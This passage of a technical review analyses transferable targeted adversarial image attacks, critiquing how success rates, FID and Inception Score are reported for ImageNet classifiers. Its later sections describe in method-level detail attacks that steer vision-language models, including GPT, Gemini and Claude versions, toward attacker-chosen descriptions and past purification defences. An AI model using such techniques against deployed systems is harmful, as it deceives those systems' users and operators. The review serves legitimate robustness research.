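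Adversarial training gave almost no protection. The adversarially trained Inception network misclassified 58.9% of the images with random targets, compared with 60.1% for the ordinary one. This is consistent with NatADiff making larger changes than the pixel-limited ones used in adversarial training, but the high error rate on generated images may also contribute.

Transfer still depended partly on the type of network. Collins and colleagues state in their slides for the ICLR 2026 conference that images made with a convolutional or transformer surrogate transfer better to networks of the same type, but their results support this only for convolutional surrogates. With ResNet-50 and random targets, the other convolutional networks misclassified 57.7% of the images on average and the transformers 45.9%. For plain guidance the gap was only three points. With ViT-H, a transformer, the convolutional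 networks made slightly more errors than the other transformers (71.2% against 68.1%). The difference for ResNet-50 suggests that its gradient still adds something that mainly affects convolutional networks, in addition to any features that all classifiers recognise.

### Cats and dogs

Collins and colleagues repeated the experiment on Oxford Pets, a dataset of cat and dog breeds. Its classes differ much less, so the attack has to add subtler features. They made five images per breed for each attack. The table shows black-box misclassification rates. "Similar" again means CLIP selected the target.

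| Surrogate → victim | Plain guidance, random | NatADiff, random | Plain guidance, similar | NatADiff, similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → ResNet-152 | 17.3% | 30.8% | 19.5% | 37.3% |
| ResNet-50 → ViT | 19.5% | 27.6% | 16.8% | 35.7% |
| ResNet-152 → ResNet-50 | 34.6% | 51.9% | 37.3% | 57.8% |
| ResNet-152 → ViT | 22.2% | 37.3% | 26.5% | 48.6% |
| ViT → ResNet-50 | 28.1% | 56.2% | 24.3% | 54.6% |
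| ViT → ResNet-152 | 22.2% | 29.2% | 24.3% | 46.5% |

NatADiff is ahead in all twelve comparisons, by 7 to 30 points. The samples are small, but the direction is too consistent to be chance. The errors are harder to interpret. A generated Persian cat with some features of a Birman may be a cat of uncertain breed, in which case the victim classifier hasn't clearly made a mistake. Collins and colleagues' human study can't settle this because it covered only ImageNet classes that are easy to recognise.

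### How much comes from boundary guidance?

None of these comparisons isolates the visible features, because NatADiff differs from plain guidance in several ways at once. Collins and colleagues also tested versions with one component removed or changed, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate and random targets:

| Version | Average of all nine | Average of the other eight |
|---|---|---|
| Plain guidance | 39.0% | 31.4% |
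| NatADiff without transforms, $\mu = 0.2$ | 48.7% | 42.4% |
| NatADiff, $\mu = 0$ | 52.1% | 46.7% |
| NatADiff, $\mu = 0.2$ | 56.8% | 51.8% |
| NatADiff, $\mu = 0.5$ | 69.5% | 65.9% |

Boundary guidance, the part of NatADiff that is meant to add features of the target class, accounts for about a quarter of NatADiff's improvement over plain guidance. At its usual setting, NatADiff gains 17.8 points over plain guidance, averaged across all nine networks. Removing boundary guidance lowers the average by 4.7 points, and removing the transforms lowers it by 8.1. If the effects simply add up, the other 5 points come from the remaining differences, such as time-travel sampling and the earlier start of the guidance, but no test separates these.

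The transforms may add visible features too. Without them, the images looked slightly better but resembled natural errors less. Removing them lowered the FID against ordinary ImageNet photographs from 66.5 to 56.7, but raised it against ImageNet-A from 77.3 to 81.7. Collins and colleagues interpret this to mean that the transforms add both artifacts and meaningful features of the target. If they are right, visible features explain more of the gain than boundary guidance alone does, but the artifacts might too.

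Higher boundary strengths lead to much more transfer, with the average rising at every step from $\mu = 0$ to $\mu = 0.5$. Image quality also improves slightly. Transfer increases partly because, at high values, some pictures contain both a tiger and a roll of toilet paper, and others are flipped-class images with no tiger. "Toilet paper" is then a correct answer, but it is counted as a successful attack. Collins and colleagues chose 0.2 because they saw no such pictures there when they inspected the results by hand, and because the FID against ImageNet-A was lowest at that value. Their later human study did find some flipped-class images. They also note that the best value seems to differ between pairs of classes.

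The wording of the combined prompt seems to matter little. The prompts joined the two classes with "and", "next to" or "behind", and a fourth version added "A photo of" before the wording with "and". Each version was tested with the classes in both orders. The average misclassification rate ranged from 54.7% to 62.4% across the prompts. With 150 images per prompt, the rate for a single victim has a standard error of about four percentage points, so chance could explain most of this range.

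The strength of the surrogate's gradient had a far larger effect. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* had already found for ordinary classifier guidance that the gradient needed a factor above 1, and that a larger factor brought the classifier's probability for the requested class close to 100%. For NatADiff, Collins and colleagues raised $s$ from 20 to 200 and kept $\mu$ at 0.2. The misclassification rate rose from 38% to 96% on ResNet-50 and from 33% to 63% on the other eight networks. These figures come from only 50 images per setting, but a 30-point increase is too large to be noise. Stronger guidance also raised the FID against ImageNet photographs from 234 to 319. (FID values from so few images are only comparable with each other.)

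Part of the higher transfer may therefore come from damage to the pictures. To guard against a related problem, Shen and colleagues guided generation with one CLIP model and used a different, larger one to measure how well the pictures matched their prompts, so that pictures tuned to the first model would not automatically score well. Their method, which combines image transforms with an adaptive step size, scored 27.7, while four earlier methods scored between 24.3 and 25.9. This suggests that better guidance can make a picture score higher with a second network without making it wrong, although they did not test the transforms separately.

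It is also uncertain whether the target's features have to be visible. *Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that classifiers keep their predictions on images from text-to-image models even when the features people rely on have been deliberately left out. The prompt "toilet paper and tiger" might therefore add cues that many classifiers respond to but people don't notice. Boundary guidance could then improve transfer even when nobody sees toilet paper in the picture. Collins and colleagues asked people only which class they saw. Testing this possibility would require asking people which features of the target they see in each image, then checking whether images with more of those features transfer better.

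## What do the reported success rates count?

The two versions of the NatADiff paper measure success differently. The first, from May 2025, lists each victim's accuracy and, separately, how often the victim output the target class. The later version counts every misclassification as a success. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and random target classes, Inception-v3 misclassified about 60% of the images in both versions, but it output the target class for only 18.7%. For NatADiff and plain guidance with this surrogate, the misclassification rates in the two versions differ by less than a percentage point, so Collins and colleagues probably kept the images and changed only the measure.

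### Two measures for the same images

The figures below come from the first version and cover images made with ResNet-50. The misclassification rates are 100% minus Inception-v3's accuracy. The other networks classified the PGD and AutoAttack images about as accurately as unattacked Stable Diffusion images, so those two attacks apparently altered generated images here.

| Attack | Target class | Misclassified by Inception-v3 | Assigned to the target |
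|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 29.7% | – |
| PGD | random | 30.2% | 0.0% |
| AutoAttack | none | 31.2% | 14.7% |
| Plain guidance | random | 35.0% | 0.2% |
| Plain guidance | similar | 42.4% | 13.5% |
| NatADiff | random | 60.3% | 18.7% |
| NatADiff | similar | 68.3% | 53.1% |

Misclassification rates overstate how well these targeted attacks transfer. Plain guidance with random targets fools other classifiers about a third of the time, but they hardly ever choose the target class. NatADiff does far better, with a targeted success rate of 18.7%, but that is still less than a third of the errors it causes.

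The two measures can also rank attacks differently. When NatADiff used a vision transformer as the surrogate instead of ResNet-50, Inception-v3 misclassified more of the images (73.6%) but assigned fewer to the target (9.7%). Collins and colleagues found visible artifacts in the images made with this surrogate, and such artifacts can cause errors without making any particular class more likely.

AutoAttack's 14.7% success rate looks strange because the attack has no target. For AutoAttack, Collins and colleagues counted a success whenever the victim output the same wrong label that the attack had produced on ResNet-50. But AutoAttack raised Inception-v3's error rate by only 1.5 points, so about 13 of the 14.7 points probably come from images that Inception-v3 would have misclassified anyway. ResNet-50 apparently makes the same mistakes on those images without any attack. Collins and colleagues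 acknowledge that natural errors can inflate the measure.

Similar targets have the same problem, since a classifier might label an unattacked tiger "tiger cat". A random target is much less likely to be output by accident. If Inception-v3's 29.7% error rate were spread evenly over the 999 wrong classes, each would come up 0.03% of the time. A target hit rate therefore needs almost no correction when targets are random, but it does need correcting when they are similar. Collins and colleagues don't report how often the victim classifiers output the similar class without an attack.

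### ScoreAdv's success rates

Huang and Tang present ScoreAdv as a targeted attack but give no formula for its success rates. The rates on black-box networks almost certainly count any misclassification, not only those into the target class.

The best evidence is Huang and Tang's result for plain PGD. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, they report success rates from 12.3% on ConvNeXt to 41.4% on one of the MLP-Mixers. In the first version of NatADiff, targeted PGD hit the target on any other network at most 0.1% of the time. Huang and Tang allowed fairly large changes, since their average peak signal-to-noise ratio for PGD was 23.9 dB, which corresponds to a root mean square change of about 16 on the 0–255 scale. But even larger changes rarely hit the target in Liu and colleagues' tests with a single surrogate.

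The pattern across victim models also fits this reading. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the two MLP-Mixers have the highest black-box rates for all nine attacks in the comparison. The Mixers may simply make more mistakes on any image, which is a more plausible explanation than nine very different attacks, some of them untargeted, all being best at steering Mixers toward a chosen class.

The supplement to ScoreAdv compares it with newer attacks, and Huang and Tang state that the comparison uses the same metrics as the main experiments. It lists NatADiff at 96.2% on ResNet-50, 18.7% on Inception-v3 and 6.6% on a vision transformer, which are exactly the target hit rates in the first version of the NatADiff paper. It lists VENOM at 45.8% on Inception-v3 and 17.2% on the transformer, which match figures in VENOM's own paper that appear to be misclassification rates. If they are, the comparison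 mixes two measures, whichever one ScoreAdv uses.

The choice of measure changes the ranking on Inception-v3. ScoreAdv's rates in this comparison are 46.7% on Inception-v3 and 40.1% on the transformer, so it seems to beat NatADiff by 28 and 34 points. But NatADiff's misclassification rates for the same images are 60.3% and 36.6%, which put it 14 points ahead on Inception-v3 and 4 behind on the transformer. This comparison is also rough, because ScoreAdv's images are partly based on photographs, NatADiff's are generated from a text prompt, and the papers may have used different transformers.

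### Errors without an attack

Generated images cause many errors before anyone attacks them. The later version of NatADiff omits this baseline, but the first version includes it for five networks:

| Network | Misclassified with no attack | Plain guidance, random targets | NatADiff, random targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (surrogate) | 26.9% | 99.6% | 97.1% |
| Inception-v3 | 29.7% | 35.0% | 60.3% |
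| Vision transformer | 22.5% | 25.9% | 36.6% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 28.4% | 31.2% | 55.1% |
| Inception, adversarially trained | 29.4% | 33.4% | 59.0% |

The ResNet-50 baseline is close to the one in VENOM's tests. Plain guidance adds only 3 to 5 percentage points to the error rate on the four black-box networks, while NatADiff adds 14 on the transformer and 27 to 31 on the other three.

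The baseline also explains a puzzling result from NatADiff's tests of guidance strength. At the lowest strength, $s = 20$, the nine networks misclassified between 26% and 38% of the images made with ResNet-50, and the rate on ResNet-50 itself was no higher than on one of its adversarially trained counterparts. With ViT-H as the surrogate, the rate was 30% on ViT-H and 24% to 34% on the other networks. Each rate comes from 50 images, so its standard error is between 6 and 7 points. Guidance this weak may have caused hardly any of the errors. (It did have some effect with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, which misclassified 46% of its own images while the other networks misclassified 26% to 36%.)

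Some of the baseline errors may come from ambiguous prompts. Collins and colleagues used the bare class name as the prompt, and a name such as "crane" can mean a bird or a machine. If Stable Diffusion draws the machine when the intended class is the bird, a classifier that labels the image as the machine is correct, but the result still counts as an error.

The error rate also depends on the diffusion model. Dai and colleagues used a latent diffusion model that takes an ImageNet class number instead of a text prompt, which avoids ambiguous names. They don't report error rates on unattacked images, but they did apply AutoAttack to images from this model, and the error rates on those were 9.3% for ViT-B and 8.9% for DeiT-B, another transformer. Small changes tuned to ResNet-50 are unlikely to make other networks more accurate, so the error rates of these two networks on unattacked images are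 probably no more than about 9%, well below the 22.5% that Collins and colleagues found for their transformer on Stable Diffusion images.

### One attack, four transfer rates

Four papers have tested AdvDiff, or a version of it, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and Inception-v3 as the victim. The success rate on Inception-v3 was 14.9% in the AdvDiff paper, 35.0% in NatADiff, 47.2% in ScoreAdv and 60.7% in VENOM.

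The first two figures are both misclassification rates, but the two teams set up the attack quite differently:

- Dai and colleagues used the class-conditional model described above, while Collins and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.5 with text prompts.
- The original attack updates the starting noise between runs. The version in NatADiff apparently has only the guidance during denoising.
- Dai and colleagues used a guidance strength of 0.7. Collins and colleagues started at 500 and added 250 after each failed attempt, though the two scales may not be comparable.
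- The original attack keeps only images that fool the surrogate, while the version in NatADiff returns its last attempt even if that attempt failed.

The gap between the two papers may come mostly from different baselines, meaning the classifier's error rates before the attack. On Stable Diffusion images, the attack raises Inception-v3's error rate from 29.7% to 35.0%, or about 5 points. Nobody has reported Inception-v3's baseline on Dai and colleagues' images, but ViT-B's is probably at most 9%. If Inception-v3's were also 9%, the attack would add about 6 points there, nearly the same as on the Stable Diffusion images.

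The 47.2% in ScoreAdv is harder to explain. ScoreAdv doesn't specify which diffusion model or guidance strength was used for AdvDiff. Its version of AdvDiff fooled ResNet-50 only 92.1% of the time, compared with 99.8% in the original paper, yet it transferred three times as well. A higher baseline or more visible damage to the images could produce this pattern.

Damage probably contributes to the 60.7% as well, as Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues argue. Their version also runs on Stable Diffusion and has a similar baseline for ResNet-50, so the difference of more than 25 points from the version in NatADiff probably comes more from the guidance than from ordinary classification errors.

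Some of the figures in the AdvDiff paper also need checking. BEiT misclassified 45.3% of AutoAttack's images, about five times the rate for ViT-B or DeiT-B, although AutoAttack used none of these networks. AdvProp, a network trained partly on adversarial images, misclassified 69.6% of them. A mistake in preparing the images for BEiT and AdvProp may explain these high rates. BEiT's error rate on DiffAttack's images is 78.0% in the main text and 38.6% in the supplement. For the attack based on the generator BigGAN, the supplement gives the same three rates (18.4%, 22.1% and 16.8%) for two different groups of three networks, possibly because of a copying error. These problems don't directly affect the figure for Inception-v3, but they are a reason not to rely on small differences between attacks.

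### Do people still see the true class?

A misclassification counts as an attack only if the picture shows the true class. Collins and colleagues found that, with the random seed fixed, raising the boundary strength $\mu$ to 0.5 produced *dual-class images*, which contain both objects, for some pairs of classes and flipped-class images for others.

ImageNet allows only one label per picture, so either label is reasonable for an image that shows both the original and target classes. Neither the misclassification rate nor the target hit rate separates these cases from real errors. The target hit rate may be distorted more, because when an image has actually changed into the target class, an accurate classifier should nearly always label it as the target.

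To check their usual setting, $\mu = 0.2$, Collins and colleagues showed 22 people 60 randomly chosen images made with ResNet-50. They included only 148 easily recognised classes, because untrained people often can't tell, for example, dog breeds apart. For each image they asked whether it contained the true class, the target class or neither. People chose the true class in 91% of cases, the target in 7% and neither in 2%.

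This is good evidence that most NatADiff images still show what they should, but the exact rates are less certain. If all 22 people saw the same 60 images, the 7% could come from as few as four or five pictures. The study also combined random and similar targets, although a blend of two similar animals is probably easier to mistake for the target than a tiger with a hint of toilet paper. None of the three answer choices was "both", so people may have assigned images that showed both classes to the true class. A control group of unattacked images would show whether Stable Diffusion sometimes draws the wrong object by itself.

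The 7% is a share of all images, not just those that fooled a particular victim, so the share among apparent hits could be higher. With NatADiff's random targets, Inception-v3 assigns about 19 of 100 images to the target. If 7 of the 100 were flipped and Inception-v3 labeled all 7 as the target, more than a third of the apparent hits would be correct answers.

The published rates can count flipped images as successes, whereas Song and colleagues' GAN study did not. Collins and colleagues point out that a real attacker could look through the images and discard the flipped ones. That is a fair point about the danger of the attack, but it doesn't change what the published rates count.

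The share of images without the true class was 9% for NatADiff, close to the 10% that Dai and colleagues found for AdvDiff. This agreement means little because the AdvDiff study used only handwritten digits, and its 1,000 judgments covered just 50 images, five of each digit.

### What image-quality scores miss

Most papers rely on automatic scores instead of human judgments. The *Inception Score* uses a classifier, usually Inception-v3, which gives each image $x$ a probability $p(k \mid x)$ for every class $k$. If $p(k)$ is the average of these probabilities over all images, the score is

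$$\mathrm{IS} = \exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_x \sum_k p(k \mid x)\,\log\frac{p(k \mid x)}{p(k)}\Big).$$

The Inception Score is high when the classifier is confident about each image and the set covers many classes, whether or not the labels are correct. A classifier that swapped the labels for tigers and toilet paper, with the same confidence, would give the same score as one that labelled both correctly. In the first version of NatADiff, the attack with similar targets fooled Inception-v3 on 99.5% of images made with its gradients. Those images had an Inception Score of 71.1, slightly above the 70.5 of unattacked images.

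The score can also fall because the attack is stronger, not because the picture is worse. Dai and colleagues noticed that it depends heavily on how well an attack transfers, since an image that confuses Inception-v3 makes the model's output less confident.

The FID compares the average features of two sets of images, $m_1$ and $m_2$, and their covariances, $C_1$ and $C_2$:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|m_1 - m_2\|_2^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(C_1 + C_2 - 2(C_1C_2)^{1/2}\big).$$

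The FID formula doesn't include labels. If every intended tiger came out as toilet paper and every intended roll of toilet paper as a tiger, FID could stay the same even though every image had flipped. Dai and colleagues also use precision, roughly the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall, the share of real images that resemble generated ones. They interpret lower precision and higher recall as signs of distorted and flipped images, but neither measures whether an image matches its intended class.

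FID also depends strongly on the number of images. At what appear to be the same NatADiff settings, FID was 242 with 50 images, 201 with 150 and 66.5 with 2,000. It can vary even between evaluations that use the same number of images. The first version of NatADiff reports 42.8 where the later one reports 66.5, although the misclassification rates barely changed.

Collins and colleagues use a low FID against ImageNet-A as evidence that their images resemble natural errors. With random targets and ResNet-50 as the surrogate, NatADiff scored 77.3. But DiffAttack, which alters photographs without a target class and adds no target features, scored 76.8. Collins and colleagues suggest that attacks on photographs score low because the original photographs do, yet they report 94.7 for the unaltered photographs. The attacks themselves therefore seem to have lowered the FID, so a low FID against ImageNet-A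 is weak evidence that images contain features of the target class.

LPIPS compares individual images, so it can measure how far an attack has moved a picture from a reference. AdvDiff's 0.03 means that the guidance barely changed the generated image, but not that the image originally contained the right object. A large value doesn't prove that the true class is gone either, since changing a tiger's pose can also produce one.

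Each image also has to be compared with the right reference image. For AutoAttack, Dai and colleagues report an LPIPS of 0.72 and an SSIM of 0.21. SSIM measures similarity, and identical images score 1. AutoAttack could change each colour value by at most 8/255, which guarantees a peak signal-to-noise ratio of at least 30 dB. Such low similarity is hard to explain if they compared each image with its own original.

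### Correcting a reported rate

With a baseline, one can estimate how many errors the attack caused. Let $e$ be the misclassification rate with the attack and $b$ the rate without it. If the attack never corrects an error, its success rate on images that the victim would otherwise classify correctly is

$$a = \frac{e-b}{1-b}.$$

For NatADiff with random targets, ResNet-50 as the surrogate and Inception-v3 as the victim, this gives $(0.603 - 0.297)/(1 - 0.297) = 0.435$. The raw rate of 60.3% becomes 43.5%. The same calculation for other attacks with this surrogate and victim gives:

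| Attack | Starting point | Error with attack | Error without attack | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain guidance, random targets | text prompt | 35.0% | 29.7% | 7.5% |
| DiffAttack | photograph | 47.1% | 7.6% | 42.7% |
| ACA | photograph | 53.3% | 7.6% | 49.5% |
| NatADiff, random targets | text prompt | 60.3% | 29.7% | 43.5% |
| NatADiff, similar targets | text prompt | 68.3% | 29.7% | 54.9% |

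After the correction, NatADiff's success rate is almost six times that of plain guidance, up from less than twice. The correction also puts ACA ahead of NatADiff with random targets.

The human study allows a further rough correction. Suppose that 9 of every 100 NatADiff images don't show the true class and that all 9 count as errors. Removing them leaves 51.3 of the 60.3 errors among 91 valid images, an error rate of 56.4%. If the baseline stays at 29.7%, the corrected rate falls from 43.5% to $(0.564 - 0.297)/0.703$, or about 38%.

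The target hit rate also falls. If 7 of the 18.7 hits per 100 images are flipped-class images, 11.7 hits remain among the 91 valid images, or about 13%. The true figure could be higher, because the 7% comes from both random and similar targets, and random targets may produce fewer flips. It could be lower if people counted dual-class images as showing the true class.

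## How is the target set when the victim is a vision-language model?

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in words. It has no fixed list of labels, so the attacker can't pick a class $\tilde y$ and raise its score. Instead, the attacker chooses a caption or a reference image, and the attack succeeds if the model's description of the altered picture matches it. For example, the attacker might need the model to describe a photograph of a tiger as "a kitchen with an oven". A wrong description doesn't count unless it matches the target, so studies of these models usually report target success, which many classifier studies leave out.

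### From a caption to something a surrogate can measure

Guo, Pang and colleagues (2024) introduced the attack AdvDiffVLM in *Efficient Generation of Targeted and Transferable Adversarial Examples for Vision-Language Models*. According to *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, it was the first attack to steer the denoising process itself against commercial vision-language models. Most other work on attacking these models uses diffusion only to generate images for another attack to use.

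Guo and colleagues took 1,000 target captions from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and had Stable Diffusion draw a picture $x_{\text{tar}}$ for each. The attack then alters a photograph until CLIP represents it much like the drawn picture:

$$\max_{x_{\text{adv}}} \; \cos\big(\phi(x_{\text{adv}}),\, \phi(x_{\text{tar}})\big),$$

where $\phi$ is CLIP's image encoder. CLIP could also compare the photograph with the caption directly. But the earlier attack AttackVLM had found that matching one image to another works better, as Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, point out.

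Guo and colleagues count an attack as a success only if the victim mentions the main object of the target. In one example, the photograph showed a seagull on a beach and the target caption described a cake with gelatins. LLaVA described a partly eaten cake with frosting, which counts as a success even though the details differ. None of the victims mentioned the target's main object when given the unaltered photographs, so the success rates need no correction for errors that happen without an attack.

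Most later studies use a language model as the judge. The victim describes both the adversarial image and the target image, and the judge scores the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. Li and colleagues count scores above 0.3 as successes, while other studies require more than 0.5. The lower threshold is generous, because the judge's usual instructions define 0.3 to 0.5 as a related theme without high similarity.

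Li and colleagues also labelled each target image with several keywords. Their attack succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-4o by the judge's score, but only 82% of the descriptions contained at least one keyword, 54% contained more than half, and 13% contained all of them. Attacks on these models also still cause errors more often than they hit the target. In an ablation in *SGHA-Attack* (2026), an attack that used only a text-matching loss fooled UniDiffuser 91.1% of the time but hit the target 48.2% of the time. With all its loss terms, the attack fooled the model 99.8% of the time and hit the target 89.4% of the time.

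### How AdvDiffVLM works

AdvDiffVLM adds noise to a photograph through the first 20% of the diffusion schedule, then denoises it with adversarial guidance.

First, as in ScoreAdv, the attack uses a mask to blend the partly denoised image with a freshly noised copy of the photograph, which gives an image $\hat x_t$. To make the mask, it computes a GradCAM map of the regions that matter for the true class and clips the values to between 0.3 and 0.7. It then draws random positions, using the clipped values as probabilities, and restores an 8×8 square of the original at each. Because of the clipping, the most important position is at most 7/3 times as likely to be drawn as the least important one. The attack can therefore change any region, and since it draws a new mask at every step, the target's features spread over the whole picture. AdvDiffuser uses its GradCAM map directly as the mask,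 which Guo and colleagues think leaves too little of the image free to change for such a hard task.

Second, the attack combines gradients from several CLIP encoders $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_M$:

$$g_t = \mathrm{clip}\Big(\nabla_{\hat x_t} \sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i \cos\big(\phi_i(\hat x_t), \phi_i(x_{\text{tar}})\big),\; -\delta,\; \delta\Big).$$

The weights $w_i$ keep the surrogates progressing together. If $r_i$ is the ratio of surrogate $i$'s latest cosine similarity to the one before it, then

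$$w_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau r_j}}{M\, e^{\tau r_i}}, \qquad \tau = 2.$$

Suppose there are two surrogates, and the similarity has just risen from 0.5 to 0.6 on the first and stayed at 0.5 on the second. The ratios of new to old similarity are 1.2 and 1.0, which give weights of 0.84 and 1.25. The next step therefore puts more weight on the second surrogate, which prevents the image from matching the target on one encoder but not the others.

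Third, the attack multiplies $g_t$ by a strength $s$, adds it to the diffusion model's score as in ordinary classifier guidance, and takes a denoising step. Guo and colleagues use $s = 35$ and $\delta = 0.0025$. The finished image becomes the starting photograph for the next pass, for ten passes in total.

They expected this to beat pixel-limited optimisation for two reasons. First, the score provides information about what natural images look like, which should allow faster progress. Pixel-limited attacks lack this information and have to take small steps, and larger steps made the similarity fluctuate wildly in their tests. Second, they expected natural-looking features to transfer better than noise. Their attack levelled off after about 200 iterations, compared with 300 for the pixel-limited ones.

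### Results in 2024

The surrogates were four versions of CLIP, two built on ResNets and two on vision transformers. The table shows target success on four open models whose gradients the attack did not use. SSA-CWA and SIA-CWA limit each pixel's change to 16/255, transform the image in many ways, and combine the same four surrogates.

| Attack | BLIP-2 | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA | Img2LLM | LPIPS | Seconds per image |
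|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSA-CWA | 23.3% | 20.6% | 40.7% | 20.4% | 0.37 | 1,225 |
| SIA-CWA | 51.8% | 47.8% | 89.5% | 40.6% | 0.33 | 732 |
| AdvDiffuser | 10.4% | 9.6% | 27.4% | 14.8% | 0.31 | 602 |
| AdvDiffVLM | 66.7% | 58.6% | 91.2% | 43.8% | 0.29 | 139 |

AdvDiffVLM was ahead on all four victim models, clearly so on two, and was about five times as fast as SIA-CWA. Simpler pixel-limited attacks took only 69 to 125 seconds, but they hit the target at most 7.1% of the time on these models.

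The other attack's lead over SIA depended on having several surrogate models. With a single CLIP model as the surrogate, SIA's images led BLIP-2 and LLaVA to produce descriptions closer to the target, and the two attacks were nearly equal on Img2LLM.

AdvDiffVLM had only a small lead over SIA-CWA on commercial models. In tests published in 2024, AdvDiffVLM reached 37% on GPT-4V compared with 35% for SIA-CWA, 17% compared with 12% on Gemini, 26% compared with 25% on Copilot, and 58% compared with 50% on Baidu's ERNIE Bot. The tests used only 100 images, so differences of this size could be chance.

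The images had an FID of 107, compared with 125 for SIA-CWA, but their LPIPS was 0.29, which is still a visible change. In a single-pass ablation, the mask lowered LPIPS from 0.27 to 0.24 and slightly reduced transfer.

AdvDiffVLM's clearest advantage was under purification. On LLaVA, purification cut AdvDiffVLM's target success rate from 91.2% to 18.0% and SIA-CWA's from 89.5% to 4.0%. On BLIP-2, AdvDiffVLM's success rate after purification was 10.2% and SIA-CWA's was 2.6%. One plausible reason is that AdvDiffVLM's changes have already survived denoising from a slightly higher noise level than the defence uses. The defence still stopped most of the attacks, and *PureProof*, a CVPR 2026 paper, describes diffusion purification as effective against current targeted attacks on these models.

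### Pixel-limited attacks overtake it

AdvDiffVLM no longer leads on target success. In March 2025 Li and colleagues published M-Attack, a pixel-limited attack. At every step it takes a random crop covering at least half of the altered photograph, enlarges it to full size, and matches it to the target image. Matching whole images gave the highest similarity on the surrogates but the worst transfer. They argue that crops force the perturbation to carry recognisable details of the target in many places.

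On 100 images, M-Attack's target success rate was 95% on GPT-4o, 78% on Gemini 2.0 and 29% on Claude 3.5. The M-Attack paper reports 2%, 1% and 0% for AdvDiffVLM. These figures seem too low, since *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports 29.1% for AdvDiffVLM on GPT-4o with a stricter threshold. The papers disagree in the opposite direction on another attack, AnyAttack, for which the M-Attack paper reports 42% and the 2026 paper 0.9%. Results for an older attack therefore deserve some suspicion when they come from a paper proposing a rival, but M-Attack beats AdvDiffVLM on every victim model in both papers.

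In tests published in May 2026, Wang and colleagues used 1,000 image pairs and a threshold of 0.5. FOA-Attack extends M-Attack by also matching small patches. Wang and colleagues' own method, PRAF-Attack, also matches the surrogates' intermediate layers.

| Attack | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 | Claude 4.7 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDiffVLM | 29.1% | 11.6% | 5.0% | 32.2% | 113 |
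| M-Attack | 68.1% | 23.0% | 27.9% | 52.7% | 105 |
| FOA-Attack | 71.2% | 27.6% | 32.1% | 59.1% | 245 |
| PRAF-Attack | 92.5% | 60.8% | 70.2% | 76.5% | 109 |

AdvDiffVLM also no longer has a speed advantage. But the success rates depend heavily on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, PRAF-Attack's rate on GPT-5.4 falls from 60.8% to 17.7%, and AdvDiffVLM's falls from 11.6% to 0.9%.

*One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) reports the highest average success rate on recent commercial models. Its method, O-Attack, matches the target image and its captions across the last several layers of three CLIP models and randomly switches off parts of those models as it runs. With a perturbation limit of 16/255, it averaged 77.1% on ten commercial models, including 77.2% on GPT-5.4 and 80.9% on Gemini 3.1. FOA-Attack averaged 44.0% with the same surrogates. When the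 limit was 8/255, O-Attack reached 47.7% on six of the ten models. More reasoning by the victim didn't reliably reduce the attack's success, and on GPT-5.5, high reasoning effort raised it from 64% to 70%. Nie and colleagues didn't compare O-Attack with any attack that uses diffusion guidance.

### A diffusion attack that borrows the crops

The diffusion approach also improved once it adopted local matching. *Transferable and Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Yao, Zhu and Zhang, 2026) presents PSI, an attack that guides denoising from the same 20% noise level as AdvDiffVLM but matches crops. The target region starts as the main object in the reference image and grows to the full image as denoising proceeds. At each step, PSI draws four random crops of the altered picture and works on the one most similar to the target region. To preserve the original photograph,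 PSI first computes the noise terms that would reproduce the photograph, then reuses them during denoising.

At the lenient threshold of 0.3, PSI's target success was 78.6% on GPT-5, 75.8% on Gemini 2.5, 81.4% on Grok-4 and 21.8% on Claude 3.5. FOA-Attack, the best pixel-limited attack in the comparison, reached 75.8%, 73.5%, 80.0% and 14.6% on the same models. AdvDiffVLM reached only 13.1% on GPT-5, apparently with the same three CLIP surrogates, so its older surrogates can't be the main reason it scored lower.

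PSI's ablation on GPT-5 separates the two ingredients:

| Version | Target success | Target success without a warning | BRISQUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 78.6% | 62.8% | 22.1 |
| Without diffusion, limit of 16/255 | 75.5% | 57.0% | 51.5 |
| Without the gradual local matching | 22.8% | 15.0% | 22.3 |

BRISQUE measures noise and blur in a single image, and lower is better. The middle column excludes answers in which GPT-5 mentioned an overlay, artifacts or other signs of tampering. Local matching accounts for 56 points of PSI's success and diffusion for 3. Diffusion mainly makes the images cleaner, so GPT-5 describes them as manipulated less often. But when Yao and colleagues asked GPT-5 directly whether an image was adversarial, it still flagged 82% of PSI's images, compared with 100% of FOA-Attack's.

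Diffusion may also help attacks survive purification, after which PSI's success rate on GPT-5 was 34.2% and FOA-Attack's was 19.7%. No published test compares PSI with PRAF-Attack or O-Attack. PSI beat FOA-Attack by only 1 to 7 points on commercial models, while O-Attack beat FOA-Attack by 33 points on average. A pixel-limited attack therefore probably has the highest target success, based on evidence up to September 2026. However, the two comparisons used different victims and thresholds, so only a direct test could confirm this.

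## How do these attacks compare with targeted attacks under a pixel limit?

Attacks that keep a pixel limit have the highest target hit rates on ImageNet classifiers, as they do on vision-language models. The best of them hits the target about 74% of the time on classifiers whose gradients it did not use. NatADiff, which uses a diffusion model without a pixel limit, hit random targets 18.7% of the time on Inception-v3. The 74% attack also uses a diffusion model (Stable Diffusion), so using one does not require dropping the pixel limit.

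### Target hit rates at 16/255

In *Dual-Flow*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested attacks on 1,000 photographs from the 2017 attack contest, using eight target classes. Each attack could change each colour value by at most 16/255, and it counted as a success only if the classifier chose the target class. The black-box columns show the average results on six other networks.

| Attack | Kind | Inception-v3 (white-box) | Six others | ResNet-152 (white-box) | Six others |
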